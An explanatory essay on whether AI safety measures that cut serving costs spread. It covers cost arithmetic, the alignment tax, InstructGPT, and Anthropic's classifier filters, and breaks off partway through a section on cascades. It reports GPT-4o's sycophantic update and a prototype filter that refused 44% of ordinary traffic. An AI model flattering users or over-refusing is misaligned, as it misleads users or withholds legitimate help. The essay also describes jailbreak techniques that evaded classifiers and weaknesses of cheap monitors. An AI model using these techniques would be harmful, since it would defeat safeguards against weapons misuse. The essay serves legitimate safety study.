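# Do AI safety measures that cut serving costs get adopted, and do they last?

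## What does a safety measure cost to run, and how could one save money?

AI safety measures are the methods developers use to keep an AI model from causing harm or escaping its operators' control. Some are applied during training and shape how the model behaves afterward. Others run every time someone uses the model, such as a filter that checks the request or a second model that checks the output. These use computing power, which costs money, so a developer that adds one usually has a more expensive product than a rival that doesn't. Many people in the debate about AI safety therefore assume that these measures will spread only with regulation or a good deal of goodwill.

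A smaller group of measures lowers, or might lower, the cost of running a model. Some researchers expect these to spread by themselves, since a company would want them even if it cared nothing about safety. To check that, we need to know roughly what running a model costs.

### From prompt to bill

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token, a unit of about one short word. It consists of a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it gets from the layer below. Llama 2 70B, an older open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Running the input through all the layers once is called a forward pass. As *Framing LLM Inference* explains, the system writes a reply by running a forward pass, picking a token from the resulting probabilities, adding it to the text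 and repeating until the model produces a stop marker or hits a length limit. A 300-token answer therefore takes about 300 passes, one after another. The customer's prompt is faster to process because the model can handle all of its tokens in parallel.

Most leading models now also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. A setting called reasoning effort controls its length. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, explains that the company hides these reasoning tokens from customers but still bills for them, without a discount. In an example from *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens when a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens to produce a 300-token answer.

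Serving cost, the cost of running a trained model for its users, then follows roughly from a short formula:

serving cost ≈ (tokens processed × computing per token) + (the same product for each extra model run alongside)

Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a rule of thumb that both *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) and *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) use. The rule counts only the parameters used for that token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, so it needs about 44 billion operations per token, fewer than the much smaller Llama.

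A 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. A request with a 1,000-token prompt, 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer therefore takes about 602 trillion operations. A safety filter could be a separate 8-billion-parameter model that reads the prompt and the answer but skips the reasoning. It would process 1,300 tokens at 16 billion operations each, about 21 trillion in all, and raise the total by 3.5%. With reasoning turned off, the main model would need only 182 trillion operations, so the same filter would add 11%. An overhead percentage therefore means little without knowing how much work the main model was doing. If the developer found a way to drop 1,000 of the 3,000 reasoning tokens without harm, it would save 140 trillion operations, nearly seven times what the filter uses.

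Operations are not dollars, though. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the chip time needed per token, in the simplest case, as the larger of two quantities:

p × N / (b × B) and 2 × N / C

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the number of requests the chip handles together, B the speed at which it reads memory and C the speed at which it calculates. The first quantity is the time the chip takes to fetch the model's parameters from memory. It fetches them once per pass for the whole batch, so the busier the service, the more users share that time. The formula leaves out the extra work that very long texts cause, but a slightly fuller version, with chip rental at $2 an hour, roughly matched what providers of open models charged in 2024. Their markup over chip rental seemed to be less than a factor of two. List prices are therefore a usable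 guide to serving cost, at least where several companies sell the same model.

*The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) itemises the cost of running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a large benchmark of text tasks. Its figures work out to about $2 per million tokens of fresh input and $12 per million tokens of output, including reasoning. At those prices, the request above costs about 4.2 cents, of which 3.6 cents is for reasoning.

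### How much of the bill is reasoning?

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports the highest figure. In its benchmark runs of reasoning models from several developers, reasoning made up 94.7% of the cost of the median run. The share rose with effort. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a test of hard science questions, it was 76.7% at high effort and 85.5% at the next setting up. But benchmark questions tend to be short puzzles with short answers, and few kinds of task would give reasoning a larger share of the cost. On the text tasks in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, reasoning made up between 28% and 81%, depending on the model.

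Costs are different again for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. An agent rereads its own growing record at every step, and providers sell this repeated input at a steep discount because they have kept the intermediate results. In the coding tasks of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), repeated input made up roughly 90% or more of the tokens, while output made up under 4% of the tokens but at least half of the cost. Much of an agent's output consists of commands to its tools, and *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts reasoning at 29% to 68% of output tokens for the two reasoning models it measured. Multiplying results from different studies gives only a rough estimate, but these suggest that reasoning accounts for roughly 15% to 35% of the bill in agentic coding. That is still a bigger target for savings than most safety filters would be.

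A model with a lower price per token can cost more to run if it uses more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on twelve kinds of task and found that in 32% of the pairings, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Repeated runs of the same query could differ almost tenfold in reasoning tokens. Showing that a safety measure saves money therefore requires measuring the total cost over many runs.

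AI prices are falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. A 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, $0.0004. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what people pay in the market, and one reader objected that part of the fall may come from investors subsidising customers.

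Companies still have plenty of reason to look for savings, including in safety measures, even though prices are falling. If the model and its filter both get 13 times cheaper, the filter's overhead is the same percentage as before, and a company comparing itself with a competitor cares about the percentage. Total spending has also risen. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Token经济，中国账本*, a cover story in the Chinese business magazine *Caijing*, report that spending on tokens grew exponentially over three years while the price per token fell by more than 90%. By June 2026, they write, Tencent had cut the token allowance of most staff outside research and development by over 60%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes competition as shifting towards cost and reliability now that the best models are close in ability.

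### The alignment tax

The usual name for the cost of safety is the alignment tax. The reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, defines it as the extra cost of making sure an AI system is aligned (does what people want), compared with building an unaligned one. That cost may be money, developers' time or lost performance.

Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI at the time, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers, computing, and human feedback. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, he roughly guessed that this tax was 5% to 20% of what its parent model, GPT-3, had cost to develop. A time-to-deployment tax is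 the delay before release, which he put at about nine months for GPT-3 and three months once the team could reuse its code and data. The development and time-to-deployment taxes arise once per model, and a developer can spread them over every later user. The performance tax recurs with each request, so it is the one that matters for serving cost.

Leike also proposed converting lost performance into money by measuring how much more computing the aligned model needs at run time to match the unaligned model. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computing is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a scoring method picks the best one. A model that always needs best-of-2 does twice the work, so its tax is 100%. For a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, Leike multiplied 4 by 10% and got 40%.

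The second figure is too high. The model would have written one answer to every task anyway, so the measure adds three answers on a tenth of tasks, or 30%. A reader made the same point under *Linkpost: Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a repost of the essay on LessWrong, calculating total computing as 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of what it was. Applying Leike's method for the second case to the first would make always running best-of-2 a 200% tax. A measure's cost is always the difference between the bill with it and the bill without it. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can switch suppliers easily.

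An alignment tax is negative when the safer option is also cheaper or performs better. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post, argues that such cases exist and that researchers should look for more of them, because companies would adopt these options out of self-interest. One reader objected that a safety technique always adds to running costs, since an agent that checks a plan for both effectiveness and ethics takes slightly longer than one that checks only for effectiveness. On this view, apparent negative taxes come from bundling a safety feature with a useful one. Another reader pointed out that even if alignment research made AI more useful on average, the easiest safe system could still be harder to build than the easiest dangerous one.

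The first objection seems right about added checks but wrong as a general law, since a safety measure can also remove work. Whether a measure saves money also depends on the baseline. Suppose a filter used to add 20% to the bill and a better version adds 1%. That saving may well decide whether companies use the filter, but the tax is still positive, because a company that ran no filter would pay less. The tax on serving is negative only if the bill is lower with the measure than without it.

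*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) notes that researchers had used the term informally and offers a mathematical definition. It treats safety and each ability as directions in the space of a model's internal values. The tax rate is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the ability directions. When the rate is zero, training can raise safety without reducing ability, and the closer the rate gets to one, the less room there is to do so. The tax is negative when the change that improves an ability points partly in the same direction as safety. The definition assumes that models store such properties as straight directions, and it covers only lost ability, so it doesn't account for a filter that runs in a separate model.

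### Add, reuse or remove

How a safety measure affects the cost of serving a model depends mostly on whether it adds computing, reuses computing the model has already done, or removes some.

The 8-billion-parameter filter in the worked example and best-of-2 both add to the serving cost. Measures like these can get cheaper if the second model is smaller or runs on fewer requests, but they can't bring the bill below what it would be without them.

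An activation probe is a very small classifier that reuses the main model's computation. It checks the internal values the model has already computed for signs of, say, a dangerous request. A probe with 10,000 weights needs about 20,000 operations per token, roughly one seven-millionth of the 140 billion needed by the model it reads, so it is practically free to run. It lowers serving costs, making it a negative tax, only if it replaces a more expensive check that the company would otherwise have run.

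Early exit saves money by stopping a computation before its usual end. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested one small model, Qwen-4B, with and without its chain of thought. Turning it off cut the average response from 8,728 tokens to 1,943, but accuracy fell from 77.1% to 53.0%, too large a loss to justify the savings. Removing only some of the reasoning may be worthwhile. Wani and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1.7 points lower on hard science questions at its maximum effort than one setting below. Measures of this sort are the ones that can lower the bill outright. They also carry a risk that a filter doesn't, because people read the chain of thought, among other things, to check what a model is doing, and the removed tokens may be the ones a monitor needed.

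Safety training doesn't fit neatly into any of these. It doesn't change the amount of computing per token, but it can change how many tokens a reply takes or how large a model a customer needs.

### What counts as adoption

People can mean very different things when they say a safety measure has been "adopted". At the lowest level, researchers have tested it but no developer has used it with customers. At the next level, a developer uses it on some real traffic, perhaps in one product or only for sensitive topics. Above that, it is on by default for all users. At the highest level, it is standard across developers, including those with no special interest in safety.

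Making a measure the default is a big step, because departing from a default takes effort. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) documents that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 uses high effort and adaptive reasoning unless a programmer specifies otherwise, and that switching the reasoning off takes an explicit instruction. Defaults differ between models, even from the same company, so a measure that is on by default in one product may be missing from another.

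A paper that reports a saving shows only that someone has tested the measure. If savings make safety measures spread, we should also see several companies using them by default, and some evidence that they adopted them because of cost. A measure can also become less widely used when a cheaper method appears.

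## Why would a saving make a safety measure spread, and did it for instruction tuning?

Competition is one reason to expect cheap safety measures to spread. Suppose several companies sell equally capable models, and one adds a safety measure that makes its model worse at some task or more expensive to run. Customers who care about the task or the price can buy from the others, so the safer company loses market share and the measure doesn't spread. Jan Leike makes this argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, for a market in which nobody enforces alignment standards on every company. He thinks some of the pressure would exist even without competitors, because a less capable model is worth less to customers, high development costs discourage investment, and each day of delay loses sales to people who would have paid for the unaligned model.

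The same reasoning in reverse implies that a measure that pays for itself will spread. The first company to use it gets a cheaper or better product, and its competitors have to copy it or lose customers. Some advocates call such a measure an alignment windfall, meaning an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful future AI and also to improve its finances within 3 to 12 months. They chose a short horizon because startups mostly plan a month or two ahead and see little difference between a safety measure that pays off in five years and one that never does.

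The windfall version also accepts that a measure could save money and still not spread, because companies can only adopt savings they know about, and a company that finds one has a reason to keep the advantage secret. Advocates conclude that researchers should look for windfalls and publicise them, which seems sensible. But allowing for ignorance also makes the theory harder to test. If companies ignore a money-saving measure, a defender can always reply that they hadn't heard of it, though this becomes less plausible the longer the measure has been public.

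### A condition for adoption

Neither version gives the size of saving that would be enough. The inequality below doesn't come from Leike or from the windfall literature. It's just a simple way of writing the trade-off down. A developer that cares only about its own interests should adopt a measure if

S + G > L + D + E

S is the saving in serving cost, which is negative for a measure that adds computing. G is the developer's private gain from safety, such as fewer scandals and lawsuits or easier hiring. L is the value of lost performance, D is the cost of delay, and E is the cost of engineering. All five are measured in dollars over the same period. Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it costs the developer money through courts, regulators or customers.

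A hypothetical measure would bring a company a private gain of $5 million but cost it $4 million in lost sales over the first year and $3 million in delay and engineering. The company would turn it down, because the costs total $7 million. If the measure also saved $3 million in serving costs, the total gain would be $8 million and the company would adopt it. A saving therefore changes the decision when the gain and the costs are already close. The same $3 million wouldn't be enough if the measure cost $50 million in lost sales, and the company wouldn't need it if the private gain were $20 million.

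Now suppose somebody invents a technique that saves $10 million a year and costs $3 million to introduce. It doesn't affect safety itself, but the company can't use it together with the safety measure. The company has already paid for the measure's engineering and delay, so keeping it is worth 3 + 5 − 4 = $4 million over the next year. Switching is worth 10 − 3 = $7 million. The company switches and loses the safety benefit, even though it values that benefit as much as before. If a company would drop a measure without its saving, the measure lasts only until a cheaper technique appears that can't be used with it.

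The condition also suggests that big developers should adopt first. Savings grow with traffic while engineering costs mostly don't, so a big developer can justify work that a small one can't. Leike notes something similar about alignment training, where a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken about the same effort to align.

### Expensive safety for a few actions

*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) points out a gap in the competition argument, which usually assumes that a company pays the safety tax on everything its AI does. If only a few actions could lead to a catastrophe, the company could apply a very expensive treatment only to those, such as heavy monitoring or a different model that its developer had tested more thoroughly or built to be more transparent. A treatment that makes an action cost 100 times as much, applied to 0.1% of actions, adds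 99 × 0.1%, or about 10%, to the total bill.

Leike's essay contains a similar calculation about using AI to do alignment research. If that work would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing a new AI system, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

But the added cost stays low only if the treatment covers a very small share of actions. At 1% of actions, the same treatment would add 99% to the bill, nearly doubling it. Actions also differ in cost. If the dangerous 0.1% were long jobs that each used ten times as much computing as the average action, they would make up about 1% of the bill, so treating them would also nearly double it. Even the original 10% increase might be prohibitive by Leike's standard if the company spreads it over all its customers, but it could instead charge the customers whose work needs the treatment. Gooen expects that some would pay 100 times the normal price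 for a more reliable agent on their most important tasks.

All of this requires knowing which actions matter, and Gooen suggests two approaches. The first is to get better at ranking tasks by their stakes. Developing and deploying a leading AI model is an obvious candidate for special treatment, and a large company's database migration is more critical than one on somebody's laptop. The second is to design the work so that the critical steps all pass through a few places. Companies already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and making everyone else send a request.

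One reader replied that developers already run classifiers on every prompt, so it wasn't clear what the proposal added. The answer was that those classifiers mostly block openly hazardous requests, such as how to build a bomb, and don't identify jobs where a mistake would do great damage. Developers already use related methods for parts of the problem, including classifier cascades and safety routing. In a cascade, a filter that takes little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that takes more. Safety routing sends sensitive conversations to a model that the developer trusts more with them.

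Gooen concedes that concentrating the tax would fail if risk were spread widely over ordinary tasks, though he doesn't expect that. It's hard to be confident either way. Access to a bank account is easy to recognise as risky beforehand, but it's hard to predict when a long, friendly conversation will lead to harmful advice. If a behaviour can go wrong anywhere, the safety measure has to cover every task, and the competition argument then applies in full.

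### How InstructGPT worked

Instruction tuning, which trains a language model to do what users ask, is such a treatment, since it changes the model itself, and it's old enough to have a track record. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next token of text from the internet, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In an example that OpenAI's researchers picked, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT, the tuned version, began the story.

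*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three training steps. In the first, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate model with 6 billion parameters that gives an answer a score, r. They fitted the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts which one a contractor would prefer:

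probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

The third step was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the model from the first step limited how much the new model could exploit errors in the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

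### What InstructGPT saved

Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, to those from the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt containing examples. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

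At two operations per parameter, the small InstructGPT needs 2.6 billion operations per token and the large GPT-3 needs 350 billion. If their answers are about equally long, a customer who switched from the large GPT-3 to the small InstructGPT would get answers that people liked better with under 1% of the computing, which is a large negative alignment tax.

The comparison is limited because contractors judged which answer they preferred, and a small model can write pleasant answers while knowing less. Many of the prompts came from customers already using early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, though the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Customers who moved to an InstructGPT model of the same size also saved nothing per token. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. This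 suggests that customers adopted it more for its better answers than for lower bills, although getting a better answer from the same amount of computing is also a kind of saving.

Instruction tuning took little computing compared with the original training. Ouyang and colleagues measure both in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest model, the first tuning step took 4.9, or about 0.13% of that, and the reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. Leike's rough figure for the development tax is higher because it also includes staff and contractors. Counting only computing, a developer that replaced the large GPT-3 with the small InstructGPT would need to generate about 15 billion tokens, or about 50 million answers of 300 tokens each, to save the 60 petaflop/s-days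 used for the largest model's reinforcement learning.

At first there was also a performance tax. After the reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. The researchers wanted to fix this partly because of the competition argument. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they wrote, and they worried that the tax would give people a reason to use unaligned models. They mixed some of GPT-3's original training into the third step, so that the model kept training on next-token prediction while it learned to score well. This reduced the declines on all the tests and raised the HellaSwag result above GPT-3's, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, a version of SQuAD and translation. A simpler fix, strengthening the penalty for moving away from the first-step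 model, never fully recovered the reading scores and greatly reduced the reward.

InstructGPT therefore easily meets the adoption condition. It gave developers a better product with little loss of performance and at a small training cost. The largest remaining drawback was the delay before release, which shrank after the first version. The method did spread. Leike's essay lists assistants from DeepMind and Anthropic that were trained similarly, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes learning a reward from human comparisons as standard in modern alignment work.

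Leike cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as an example of the opposite case, in which a safety measure has a positive tax. OpenAI launched it with cautious safety restrictions that also hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people used them. This fits the competition argument, but as Leike notes, it's only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For example, Stable Diffusion was free to download. The comparison adds little to the argument unless the effect of the restrictions can be separated from the effects of price and image quality.

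### Did developers adopt safety or usefulness?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT mostly to be useful, though it is often the first example people give of safety that pays for itself. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the contractors who supplied the training data were told to put helpfulness first. They were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they mostly followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

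Instruction tuning did improve safety in some ways. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

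These results fit a model that had become better at following instructions. That ability is part of alignment, and a model without it is hard to make safe. But it's different from refusing to do harm, and it was what customers were paying for. The cheapest model, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, is also a poor example of safety at no extra cost. It beat the large GPT-3 in the preference ratings but was slightly less truthful on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of its own size.

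An early hint of another problem was that InstructGPT sometimes went along with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that the sock might help the brain come out of its altered state, before adding that no hard evidence supported them. The researchers thought this happened because few training prompts contained false premises, and that adding more would greatly reduce it.

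### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Three years later, OpenAI was still training its models on human feedback. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, *The New York Times*, 2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

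The training still had the same basic form as InstructGPT's, with examples of good answers first and reinforcement learning after, but OpenAI had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. A survey of which companies trained on human feedback would have shown no change that week, even though the assistant had become less honest, and honesty was one of the training's aims.

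Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically how this can happen. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time before this training, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correcting one, the trained model agrees 54% of the time with β at 1 and 76% with β at 2. If correcting answers score higher, the same training makes the model agree less often.

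To see which case is more common, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then ran best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of n answers. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. So RLHF doesn't always make a model sycophantic, because it strengthens whatever behaviour the reward model scores higher.

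Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. This requires reliably detecting such endorsements during training, which is hard when the belief is only implied, and they haven't tested their version on a real training run.

### Why testing didn't stop it

OpenAI tested the update on a small share of users before the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that users preferred this version's answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that something was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results. It had no test for sycophancy in its release process, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged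 sycophancy, while three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

Users outside OpenAI's tests seem to have similar tastes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy, since it increases engagement.

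In the adoption condition, G is the developer's private gain from safety. G may be negative for honesty towards users, at least over the few weeks that a product test covers. If so, even a free measure fails the condition, and a saving in serving costs would have to make up for the lost engagement. The instruction-following that sold InstructGPT didn't have this problem, because customers notice right away when a model ignores a request, while they may never notice when it wrongly agrees with them.

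The private gain can also change quickly. Users' public complaints made the update an embarrassment within two days, which was enough to make OpenAI withdraw it but not to get rid of sycophancy. OpenAI later admitted that the version it restored, from late March, was also too sycophantic, but going back further would have meant giving up gains in mathematics, science and coding. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT.

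GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts who compared the two found it safer. Some users complained that it was cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff in a "Code Orange" announcement that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality, but it didn't bring GPT-4o back as the default. In early 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still used the model every day, and some of them protested.

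## How did safety filters become cheap enough for everyday use?

Instruction tuning gave customers a better assistant, so companies had a commercial reason to pay for it. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is harder to sell, because it adds cost and honest customers rarely notice it unless it refuses something harmless. Filters are a good test of whether cost decides which safety measures spread, because their cost has fallen sharply in a short time.

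The best public record comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get help a model would normally refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field such as chemical weapons.

### The first version

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers varied them by translating them, rewording them or adding known jailbreaks. They trained two language models on the examples to act as classifiers. The input classifier checks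 the prompt. The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that estimate gets too high.

The prototype's classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and no single attack got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product regardless of what it cost to run.

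The next version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the classifiers, along with many more examples of harmless content. In automated tests, it cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. Serving cost rose by an estimated 23.7%, more than twice the 10% that Jan Leike thought might be prohibitive. Sharma and colleagues calculated that estimate by applying costs per token to a random sample of real queries.

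### Why Anthropic paid for it anyway

Anthropic first used the filters on a released model on May 22, 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It did so because of its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and ties each one to a level of protection. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections if it reaches this threshold or if Anthropic can't yet show that it is far enough below it.

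ASL-3 requires security against theft of the model and safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability". It doesn't require a classifier, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers as central to how the company meets the standard. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was over the threshold for ASL-3, so it applied the protections as a precaution and kept the option of removing them later. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic expected "moderate" overhead but gave no number. Anthropic says it released the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard, which relies on training the model to refuse.

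A company first used the expensive version of the filter on one model, for one kind of weapon, because it had committed to a measure of this kind. No one had yet made the filter cheap, so low cost did not drive this first adoption.

### A better filter that cost more

Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking text. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which saw only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question.

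They measured how well this worked by counting high-risk jailbreaks, meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found fewer than half as many per attempt as with the older pair of filters. But a Haiku-sized model now had to process the answers too, which a smaller model had done before, and the new system needed 50% more computing than the old one.

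### How a linear probe works

Anthropic brought the cost down partly by using activation probes. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. If there were only three activations (0.5, −1.2 and 2.0), with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.8 and a b of −3, the total would be −1.5 and the probability would be 18%. To train the probe, researchers take many exchanges already labelled harmful or harmless and adjust the weights until the probabilities fit the labels.

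The activations are informative because the main model can't write a sensible reply without representing what the request is about. The probe reuses that work with little extra computation, while a separate filter has to process the whole text again. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe that uses all of them needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. However, a probe must be trained on the activations of the model it guards, so a developer needs a new one for each model.

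A single token can also score high for no good reason, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. That way, only a consistent run of high scores would count. They also weighted training toward the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, because many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly and each exchange is labeled only as a whole. Each change reduced the number of jailbreaks that got past the probe, and using both worked best.

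### The 2025 study of cheap monitors

Anthropic had already compared several ways of reusing a model's computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained filters on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to get information about biological weapons. They tested the filters on harmless prompts and about 6,500 harmful ones, some of them from people who had attacked the original classifiers. The filters checked only prompts, which make up most of the tokens a service processes. The researchers mainly compared them with a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computing needed by the model it guarded.

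The best of the low-overhead methods reused the main model's computation up to the last layer, then ran a copy of that layer retrained to classify the prompt instead of continuing it. It performed slightly better than the classifier with 25% overhead, while adding only about 4%. The 4% figure is only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement.

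A linear probe with an illustrative overhead of 0.1% did better than a separate classifier with 2% overhead and worse than one with 9%. This probe kept a running average of its scores and used the highest value. Averaging scores over the whole prompt let a long harmless text mask a short dangerous passage, and a probe that did this performed worse than even the smallest separate classifier.

However, nobody had attacked these filters. The study used prompts from human attackers who had been trying to beat other classifiers on other models, so the results may overstate how well the cheap methods work.

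### What a cascade costs

Anthropic also saved money with a classifier cascade, in which the expensive filter checks only the cases that a cheap one finds suspicious. Its cost is

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of running the first stage on all traffic, C₂ is what the second stage would cost if it checked everything, and f is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates.

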